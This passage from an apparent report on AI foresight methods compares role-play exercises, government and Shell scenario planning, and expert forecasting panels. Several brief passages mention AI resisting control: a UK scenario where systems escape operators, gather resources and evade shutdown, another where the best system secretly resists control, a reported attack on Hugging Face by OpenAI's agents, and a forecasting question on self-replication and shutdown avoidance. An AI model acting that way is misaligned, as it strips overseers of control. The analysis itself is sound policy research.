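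Even so, AI exercises could copy most of this method at almost no cost. Before the exercise, organisers could ask players how likely a new law is to take effect before the systems it covers are released, then ask again after the debrief and three months later. They could also create a control group by recruiting twice as many people as they need and randomly choosing half to play a month later. Both groups would answer the first two surveys before the second group plays, so any difference between them would come from the exercise.

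If the exercise had as large an effect as World Climate had on urgency (0.38), organisers would need about 110 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In practice they would need somewhat more, because players in the same session influence one another. At ten players a session, 220 people would fill 22 sessions, about half the number in the study of Intelligence Rising.

### When somebody had to decide

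Players can change their beliefs and still go back to their earlier plan, as historical cases from the top of government show. In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held two war games, Sigma I in April and Sigma II in September, about American pressure on North Vietnam. Senior officials took part in the second, including McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. In the games, bombing failed to break North Vietnam's will and drew the United States further into the war.

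In March 1965 Johnson began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign that lasted until 1968, and sent the first U.S. ground combat units to South Vietnam. Historians such as H. R. McMaster regard the games as a warning that Johnson's advisers did not act on.

Poor communication can't be the whole explanation, since some of those advisers had been players. But a player could reasonably doubt the result. Americans had to decide how Hanoi would react, and a player who believed in bombing could think those Americans had made Hanoi too stubborn. The failure of bombing in a game also didn't show that withdrawing would turn out better. The games are also famous because the war went badly, and people rarely write about war games whose warnings officials ignored without harm.

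A business case is similar, with less at stake. In 1999 New Zealand's government split its remaining electricity generation business into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how they would behave in the wholesale market, so its executives played the new companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. In these roles, the executives behaved so differently from how they thought the companies should and would behave that they ignored the result. They also tried game theory, which didn't help. Toby Stevenson, who ran Contact's electricity trading, told Green in 2000 that the role-play had already predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost".

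The executives had produced this behaviour themselves, yet they still trusted their earlier opinion more. Stevenson's account is one manager's recollection, and it omits what the role-play predicted and how much the mistake cost. Ignoring the role-play may not have been foolish at the time, because single role-plays in Green's later experiments were wrong nearly four times in ten. The executives could have made the result harder to dismiss, though no more accurate, by writing down beforehand what behaviour would surprise them and what they would do if they saw it.

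Players in an exercise on AI and animal welfare had the opposite problem. They believed the result but had no plan that it could change. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who met in Warsaw in September 2025. For three hours, they played governments, AI companies, farming businesses, campaigners, funders and the media. The organisers wanted to test whether the movement's usual methods of achieving change would still work if AI advanced quickly.

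The game began in January 2029, with China promoting an AI system for raising caged chickens at home and in Africa. Campaigners held large protests in several African regions, but the chicken was cheap and widely available, and consumers kept buying it. The US government banned cultivated meat (grown from cells, without slaughter) in the first round, and later took away some groups' charitable status. Employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the company's AI could replace them and the government ordered their dismissal. By the end, the United States and China were close to war, and food security mattered far more to governments than animal welfare.

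The strike is the most useful episode for testing the assumption of gradual progress. A plan that relies on employees' bargaining power works only while the company needs them, and slower AI progress would leave more time to use that power. Campaigners don't need to play another game to check how far it has already eroded.

One player said the game had strengthened their view that time was running out to influence the future for animals. Another thought the animal movement should stop relying on what had worked over the past ten years. The organisers recommend preparing for sudden donations from people made rich by AI and building relationships with AI companies, but they do not report that any group has changed its plans. One player said that the animal groups had arrived "woefully underprepared", and that such games could be useful for testing strategies once the movement had developed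 them.

The exercise's design also strongly influenced the result. The organisers based their game on one in which the United States and China race towards superintelligence, and they say that if they ran it again, they would require more of the players' actions to concern animals. The players knew far more about campaigning than about how governments act on the brink of war. They may be right to have lost faith in mass campaigns, but the game alone is weak evidence for abandoning them.

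### Persuasion

In all these cases, an organiser could be wrong to be pleased that players changed their minds. Intelligence Rising's designers want the game to explore possible futures and raise awareness of the risks. Someone who wants players to leave worried has less incentive to notice when the game worries them for no good reason. Outsiders may also mistake the designers' assumptions for results. In 2025 Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition, although the designers had written rules under which companies race unless governments act early.

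The climate exercises have the same double purpose. Drew Jones, a co-founder of Climate Interactive, said in Anthrodendum's *Role-playing urgency* (2018) that he looked for ways to make people "viscerally experience" the distant effects of their actions. The 2018 study suggests he succeeded. Players whose sense of urgency or hope grew also became more willing to act, while gains in knowledge were not significantly linked to willingness to act. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suspect that seeing the frightening message as the result of their own decisions keeps players from resisting it. The same effect could keep players from resisting a false message.

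World Climate has a good answer to this worry because its model, C-ROADS, closely reproduces climate records going back to 1850, and players who think it exaggerates can change how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and run it again. AI games have no such record to match, but their designers can still publish the odds behind every dice roll, let players replay a turn at a slower pace and, as in the early games of Intelligence Rising, use the debrief to collect objections to the rulings.

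Debriefing and open rules help most when the players know enough to object. A former official will probably notice if a game misrepresents Congress, but a student may not, and neither may know whether the game's pace of AI progress is realistic. Players may also hesitate to object because the facilitator who leads the debrief is often one of the designers and has been in charge for several hours. Debriefing and open rules therefore give players a chance to challenge the designers' views, but their use doesn't show that any player did so.

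Organisers could measure the persuasion directly by tossing a coin before each session to decide whether AI advances quickly or slowly in the game, then asking players about the real world as well as their plan. The answers below are invented.

| Average answer | Before play | After a fast game | After a slow game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI will be able to do most office work | 2036 | 2031 | 2039 |
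| Chance that our licensing plan works if AI advances quickly | 50% | 15% | 45% |

A coin toss contains no information about how fast AI will advance. If players' dates move towards the pace they were assigned, as in the top row, the game has persuaded them without giving them a reason. The bottom row shows what a useful test would look like, because only the players in the fast game saw their plan under pressure. If the dates did not change but confidence in the plan still fell, the designers would have a strong reply to the charge of persuasion.

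## Scenario planning: Shell and governments' scenarios for AI

Role-play organisers have to run at least two games to let players see how their plan would fare under both fast and slow AI progress. Scenario planners instead describe both futures in writing and check the same plan against each.

Scenario planners start from a decision. For example, a health ministry might be considering a ten-year contract for an AI system that reads hospital scans. The planners list the forces that could affect the contract, such as the pace of AI progress, the number of suppliers and the ageing of the population. Ageing is important but nearly certain, so it appears in every scenario. The pace of progress and the number of suppliers are also important, but uncertain. The planners choose two possible outcomes for each, which gives four combinations. They drop any combination that contradicts itself and write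 a story for each of the rest, explaining how that future came about.

Then they check the contract against each story. It might work well in three. In the fourth, AI improves quickly, a dozen firms sell it, and the ministry is stuck with an outdated system at the old price. Even without knowing how likely that future is, the ministry can see that it would want the right to leave after three years. But it would need at least a rough probability to decide how much to pay for that right.

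### Shell before the oil shock

Pierre Wack, who led the scenario work at Shell, recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that the first attempts failed. At Shell's French company, he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, into four futures. They were reasonable, but managers could not use them. In 1971, a set of scenarios for the whole company proved no more useful to people who regularly decided whether to risk $50 million on drilling.

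Wack's team concluded that it had to separate uncertain events from "predetermined" ones, which were still to come but whose causes had already happened. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the towns downstream will have high water within days.

Demand for oil was about to use up the world's spare production capacity. The team then looked at the exporting countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but couldn't usefully spend the income from pumping as much as the oil companies wanted, while Indonesia could have spent the money but didn't have enough oil. According to Wack, no exporter had both ample reserves and a use for the extra income, so producers would soon prefer higher prices to higher output.

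Shell's managers assumed that demand would keep growing smoothly and that the company could keep adding oil fields, refineries and tankers to meet it. In September 1972, the team showed them two groups of scenarios. In the first, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the second, there was enough oil, and the team spelled out what that would require.

One future in the second family needed three miracles. First, every oil region had to yield the necessary reserves, and Shell's exploration staff gave each one a 30 per cent chance. With five independent regions (an invented number), the chance of all succeeding would be 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Second, producing countries had to pump oil even though they couldn't spend the money it earned. Third, no war or accident could disrupt production anywhere, because there would be no spare capacity to make up the loss.

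This is close to the test of assumptions that role-play organisers say they want. The team had built the second family of scenarios to fail, so Rubel's warning about games designed to discredit an idea applies here too. But managers could check the estimates with their own exploration staff, while most role-play participants have no similar way to check an outcome decided by dice.

The senior managers were impressed and extended scenario planning across the larger companies in the group. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He decided that his goal had to be to change how managers pictured the world, rather than to produce a good document.

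In the 1973 scenarios, the team therefore treated the disruption as certain and told each group of managers what it meant for them. Refiners and marketers, for example, learned that they were about to become a low-growth industry. The team added two "phantom" futures in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early.

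Shell had also warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and those talks convinced the team that governments would react only after the event. If the team was right, an earlier warning about AI might not help a government much either.

### How much credit scenarios deserve

The Arab oil embargo came in October 1973, and Wack writes that it soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. That makes it very hard to tell how much the scenarios had changed managers' minds. The embargo would have changed them even without the scenarios, and Wack gives no record of what managers believed just before it.

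According to *Scenario Planning*, Shell rose from seventh to second place among the large oil companies, though scholars dispute whether scenarios caused the rise. Wack himself offers a rival explanation. He says Shell was already less centralised than its competitors and then decentralised further, which helped it adjust faster. He attributes the further decentralisation to the scenarios, but they did not cause Shell to be less centralised in the first place.

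Before Shell adopted scenario planning, its studies of the year 2000 and its fifteen-year plans had also produced the central insight, that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. The scenarios refined this insight, but their main purpose was to convince managers of it.

Harvard Business Review (2013) defends Shell's method by saying that it "has never really been about predicting the future", which is a fair account of Wack's aim. The method's most famous success, describing an oil crisis before it happened, is therefore the wrong kind of evidence for it. A list of decisions that Shell made differently because of the scenarios, including the ones that turned out badly, would be better evidence. strategy+business suggests that heeding the scenarios might have saved Shell from some extremely costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s, so even the company that knew the method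 best didn't always use it.

Wack led Shell's scenario team for a decade and was advising other companies on scenarios when he wrote his account, so he had reason to present the method as a success. His most believable figure is therefore the two-thirds of decision centres that he admits were not acting on the 1972 scenarios.

### Britain's five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) applied scenario planning to AI. The office, which advises the British government, prepared them for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025. It consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

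Taking only the two extremes of each of the five uncertainties gives 32 possible futures. The office compared the outcomes in pairs and removed the combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the most diverse and interesting, and the office wrote up five. It scored each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Future | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
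|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source models cause accidents and misuse | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Firms automate jobs with specialised systems, and the public objects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many middling systems circulate, some made for malicious use | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A system too general to test fully may be spreading through the economy | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
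| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected, and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Capability scores 4 or 5 in three of the five futures. The experts were voting for variety, so this doesn't mean they thought rapid progress had a 60 per cent chance.

The office suggests that officials use the scenarios to work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, to test a policy in each future and see where it fails, or to ask what a sudden shock would do to their plans. The office assumed that the British government does nothing new before 2030, to leave room for the officials' own policies. It also left out any future that was largely benign, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action.

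Leaving government out of the scenarios makes sense for testing what a policy would achieve, but it makes them a poor test of whether the policy would arrive in time. An official can ask whether a licensing law would help in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", but she can't learn from the scenario whether Parliament would have passed it by then. She has to assume a timetable, and she may well choose the one her department is hoping for.

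### What three years did to the futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the set in June 2026. It again has five futures, now grouped by the pace of progress:

| Pace to 2030 | What AI can do | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
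| Takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Take-Off |

Events have contradicted AI Disappoints more than any other scenario. In the first set, the low end of the capability scale meant gradual improvement and systems limited to "call and response", answering one request at a time under human oversight. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figures showing that, by February 2026, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The office now considers it unlikely that AI will conclusively disappoint. Even its lowest capability score now means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and in Slow Burn, AI systems write nearly all code.

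An official who used AI Disappoints as her cautious baseline in 2023 would therefore find that AI had passed it four years early. AI Disrupts the Workforce also looks dated because it relied on specialised systems. Its successor, Transformation Economy, has general systems that can do most of what a remote worker does. The office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge to form Take-Off, because the two overlapped.

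None of this rules out a slowdown. In both slow futures, progress continues until 2028, when computing power runs short, so measurements from 2026 can't count against them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an "extraordinary pace of development", based on research on more than 30 advanced systems. But the institute also worked on the new scenarios, so its report isn't an independent check on them. The same caution applies to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a 2026 paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its lead author, Hamish Hobbs, was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British update.

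Open Frontier is the most useful of the new futures for anyone who assumes that gradual progress would give governments time. In this scenario, progress slows, but governments still struggle because anyone can download a system nearly as good as the best and remove its safeguards. Some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown. In July 2026, a month after the office published the scenario, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This was a single, much smaller incident, but it happened long before 2030.

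The office says departments across government have used the first set. It also describes how the Department of Health and Social Care revised three of the new futures, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, after interviews with clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others. The department left out both slow futures because it assumed that AI would be highly capable.

That replaces the assumption of gradual progress with the opposite assumption instead of testing it. A plan to run clinics with far fewer staff might work in all three chosen futures but fail in Slow Burn, where AI still needs regular human help. Wack's phantom futures would be an easy remedy. The department could keep its three fast futures, delay the advances in each by five years, and ask what it would regret having bought. The office doesn't name any policy that the department changed because of the exercise.

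### What scenarios do to judgement

When people are asked for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, they usually give one that is too narrow. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, found in experiments published in 1993 that people widened their ranges after working with scenarios. An official who first expected AI to do most office work between 2032 and 2035 might widen that range to 2029–2042. This is an improvement if she was overconfident, but a range can also become too wide to be useful. Only checking many such ranges against what happened would show whether scenarios more often correct overconfidence or make ranges too wide.

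Phadnis and colleagues (2015) worked with specialists judging long-term investments in their own field. A scenario made an investment look better or worse depending on how useful the investment would be in that future. After seeing several scenarios, the specialists tended to prefer more flexible options. These findings suggest that the choice of scenarios can affect which investments people favour, so a health department that reads only about highly capable AI will probably come to favour investments that need it.

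The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios can also distort experts' judgment. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described asking experts for the probabilities of a set of outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen. After they had worked through detailed scenarios for the different outcomes, their probabilities added up to more than 1. The experts most open to competing ideas, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible to this error.

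The three paces of progress in the British update can illustrate the error, because only one of them can be correct for 2030. The official's answers in this example are invented.

| Pace to 2030 | Before reading | After reading | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Continues | 50% | 60% | 44% |
| Takes off | 20% | 35% | 26% |
| Total | 100% | 135% | 100% |

Suppose someone sells her three tickets, each of which pays £100 if its future comes true. At her new probabilities, prices of £40, £60 and £35 seem fair to her, so she pays £135 for tickets that together are certain to pay exactly £100. A department makes the same mistake when it budgets for each future separately, based on how likely each one felt on the day of the workshop.

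Rescaling makes her probabilities add up to 100 per cent, but her estimate for take-off has still risen from 20 to 26 per cent, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. Take-off gained the most because it started lowest and had the most vivid story.

Detail can mislead readers because it makes a future easier to imagine while making it less likely. In the Take-Off scenario, AI surpasses the experts, the leading American companies merge into a partnership with their government, and the best system secretly resists control. All three together can't be more likely than the first alone. If the first has a 20 per cent chance and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of following, the whole story has a 5 per cent chance. A reader who finds it gripping may easily put the chance at 35 per cent. *AI 2027* carries the same risk, although it offers readers two endings.

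Wack used detail in his three miracles to make a future less believable. Managers found continued growth easy to believe until they saw a list of what it required, which made it look absurd. Officials could test a vivid future the same way, by listing everything that has to happen first and putting a probability on each item. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities and says its futures can overlap, so its text avoids the error Tetlock identified. Readers can still assign their own probabilities and make that error themselves.

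### Rivals who never answer back

In Take-Off, the United States keeps the best AI to itself for several months, then gives Britain and its other closest intelligence allies limited access. A British department could build a plan around that delay, and the plan would always pass a test against the scenario, because the scenario fixes what the United States does.

A person playing the American president could demand British support for tighter controls on chip exports in return for access, or cut Britain off after a leak. The department would then have to find out whether its plan would still work under a bargain it hadn't expected.

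Shell's planners worked without live opponents. They asked themselves what they would do if they were Iranian and concluded that they would hold back oil too. Green and Armstrong later found that this kind of imagining did little better than guessing. It worked for Shell, probably because a producer's interests followed from a few figures, such as its reserves and how much money it could spend, and didn't depend much on a long exchange of moves. Governments and companies racing to build AI, however, react to one another constantly, and much of what they would need to know about each other is secret.

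Written scenarios do have the advantage of giving every department the same future to plan against, whereas each game would turn out differently. The thirteen British departments and agencies that took part in the workshops for the 2026 set can all check their plans against the same Take-Off scenario. A department could combine a shared starting point with the unpredictability of a game by starting one from the situation Take-Off describes in 2029, with outsiders playing the American and Chinese governments. Someone would also have to play the British government, which has taken no new action in the written scenario.

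## Expert elicitation: a forecasting tournament and a standing panel

The British government's scenarios for 2030 come without probabilities, so an official can't tell from them how much attention the Take-Off scenario deserves. Expert elicitation produces such probabilities. Much of this work on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group. The researchers behind it ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, and the Institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. Some of the forecasts can now be checked against what happened, and both the experts and the practised forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve.

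### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half the participants were specialists in these subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. Some questions concerned the next few years and others the rest of the century.

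From June to October 2022, participants went through four stages, starting with individual forecasts and moving on to team debate. As in the Delphi method, they could revise their forecasts after reading other people's reasons. Accurate forecasts could win cash prizes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the design also encouraged people to write reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate. Without that incentive, a specialist might have kept useful knowledge to herself.

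According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good estimates. In most cases that didn't happen. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence" after months of debate and millions of words, with the widest disagreement on AI. The experts thought AI much more likely to cause human extinction than the superforecasters did.

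If months of argument with prizes at stake barely change people's views, organisers of a four-hour game that changes them a lot should ask what in the game caused the change.

### Scoring the short-term forecasts

When the Institute reviewed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to results that AI later achieved.

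| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Those probabilities give Brier scores on the Olympiad question of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Lower scores are better, and an uninformed forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

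The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives a ratio between 2 and 4. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but only if the outcomes are independent. All four reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so the evidence for trusting the experts is probably closer to a single ratio than to the product.

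Results on climate technology are also evidence against concluding that the experts were simply better forecasters. Both groups expected too much progress, the experts more so. The median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster said 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. These were different experts from the ones on AI, but it looks as if specialists may be more hopeful about technology in their own field, which helps their scores when progress speeds up and hurts them when it stalls.

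Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend.

The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Someone who always expects the world to stay much the same will therefore build up a good record, and may deserve it, but it's hard to tell from that record on which one subject the habit fails. An official who assumes AI progress will be gradual could have a long history of being right about everything else.

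Accuracy on the short-term questions also doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe about the long-term ones. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100. Only 38 questions have resolved, so a modest correlation could still appear when the next batch resolves in 2030.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts to find out why the two sides disagreed so strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried experts were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert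 spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10 per cent chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them explained that politicians and the public had started paying attention to the risks of AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Seeing institutions begin to react had made these three more hopeful about the institutional half of the gradual-progress assumption.

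Both groups thought AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the worried participants. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

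The study got people to state the assumption and recorded whether they gave it up, but it did not put them in a situation where the assumption could fail, which a test also needs. Instead, the sceptics heard arguments that the world might change fast, and they generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the others would be reassured if none did.

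Rosenberg and colleagues use a hypothetical participant to show the value of a good crux. Her initial forecast is 25 per cent, and she gives some event a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it does, she will lower her forecast to 6.2 per cent; if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7. To be consistent, the two new forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 25 (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). A matching sceptic starts at 1 per cent and would move to 3.37 or 0.41. Even a question this informative leaves them far apart. The METR crux was expected to shrink the typical gap between a sceptic and a worried participant by only about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

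It would be interesting to ask the same eleven sceptics the old questions again. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may not meet the exact terms of any crux, but it is much closer to a demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), involves far more people and takes much less of each person's time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words in total to explain their answers.

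LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can record changes in their views, which hardly any AI role-play has done. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

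Those figures come from the Institute's survey of April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists also gave forecasts for AGI, defined as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

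The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives at all, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. If we treat the panel as a single forecaster, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 if it came at all, or 20 per cent overall. For a ministry whose plan needs until 2045, the median is somewhat reassuring, but the 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 is much less so.

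Governments would also face trouble well before AGI, as defined here, arrives. In the next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event did happen, there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. That works out at about a 16 per cent chance within five years, so the AGI date is probably the wrong deadline for officials to use.

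### Too slow again

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Institute says recent results suggest that the median expert on its panel "is substantially underestimating" AI progress, the same mistake forecasters made in 2022. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the post fairly objects that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

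The spring survey provides a second case. Panelists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person takes. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the median forecast with more than seven months left in 2026.

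*AI 2027* erred the other way, since events in 2025 moved at about two-thirds of the pace it predicted. Both errors are visible only because the forecasters wrote down numbers, and this is elicitation's main advantage over role-play. The tournament's forecasts were tested against events its organisers didn't control, such as whether an AI won gold at the Olympiad, whereas the facilitator of Intelligence Rising decides whether a team's AI is safe.

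LEAP gives up some of that advantage when it asks about things that are hard to measure. Its AGI question resolves when most panelists agree, so the forecasters are also the adjudicators. A similar question in the first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that panelists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, not how likely each outcome was. An average answer of 23 per cent for one description could mean that everybody expects a minority to choose it, in which case it has almost no chance of winning the vote. It could also mean a 23 per cent chance that everybody chooses it. The Institute has since reworded its report.

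The critique also argues that the slow scenario is so advanced that it amounts to AGI or nearly so, although the Institute describes it as a world in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. If the critique is right, no option resembles a real slowdown, and panelists who believe in gradual progress have to choose a scenario that already assumes very advanced AI.

### Whether governments will act

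One LEAP question bears on whether governments respond in time. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25 per cent chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not settle the forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models.

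A panelist who had foreseen a sudden, severe intervention would get no credit for it. But the wording did distinguish stopping a system before release from withdrawing it afterwards, a distinction that might be lost in a game. Panelists who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not its release, and the June order fits that argument fairly well.

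The median expert on the panel gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress to 2030 was slow, and a 5 per cent chance if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before then. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the newest survey found for this report, from June and July 2026, which applies the same method to benefits. The median expert in that survey expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 after slow progress, and 500,000 after rapid progress.

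Medians like these can hide what panelists think. In one survey, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that the Institute's blog post left out how many of them thought this would mean little because the test favours questions with plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in making this point, but the passages it quotes come from the Institute's own report.

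A single probability can also hide how much is unknown. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die with a star on one face and three more faces that might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. An official would want to know both figures, particularly if it is easy to find out what is on those three faces.

### A treaty after a serious incident

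None of these questions covers what one government will do if another moves first. A conditional question, such as how likely a treaty between the United States and China would be after a serious AI incident, can partly address this.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70 per cent of respondents said a binding treaty or a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent. This shows broad agreement on the direction of the effect, but not on its size. Those respondents could all believe, for example, that an accident would raise the chance of a treaty only from 5 per cent to 6.

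The starting probability comes from forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks. They estimated a 6.6 per cent chance that, by 2029, an international AI body that includes both countries will exist or have been agreed by treaty. The other numbers here are invented. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident in time to matter, and a 5 per cent chance of a treaty without one, then the chance of a treaty after an incident must be 21 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.066.

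The arithmetic is useful for showing people when their estimates don't fit together. An official who accepts the 6.6 and 10 per cent figures but is, say, 60 per cent confident that a disaster would lead to a treaty is implying that the chance of a treaty without an incident is less than 1 per cent. She may believe that, but more likely she will want to change one of her numbers, and she will have found the problem without anyone arguing with her.

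The 21 per cent still hides China's response, so the panel could split the question again.

| What China does after the incident | Chance of this response | Chance of a treaty if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to discuss inspections | 45% | 40% |
| Blames the United States and speeds up its own programme | 55% | 5% |

These also combine to 21 per cent. If the chance of an offer were 20 per cent instead of 45, the chance of a treaty would fall to 12 per cent. The forecast depends heavily on the middle column, which holds the kind of judgement Green and Armstrong found people make badly when they only imagine the other side.

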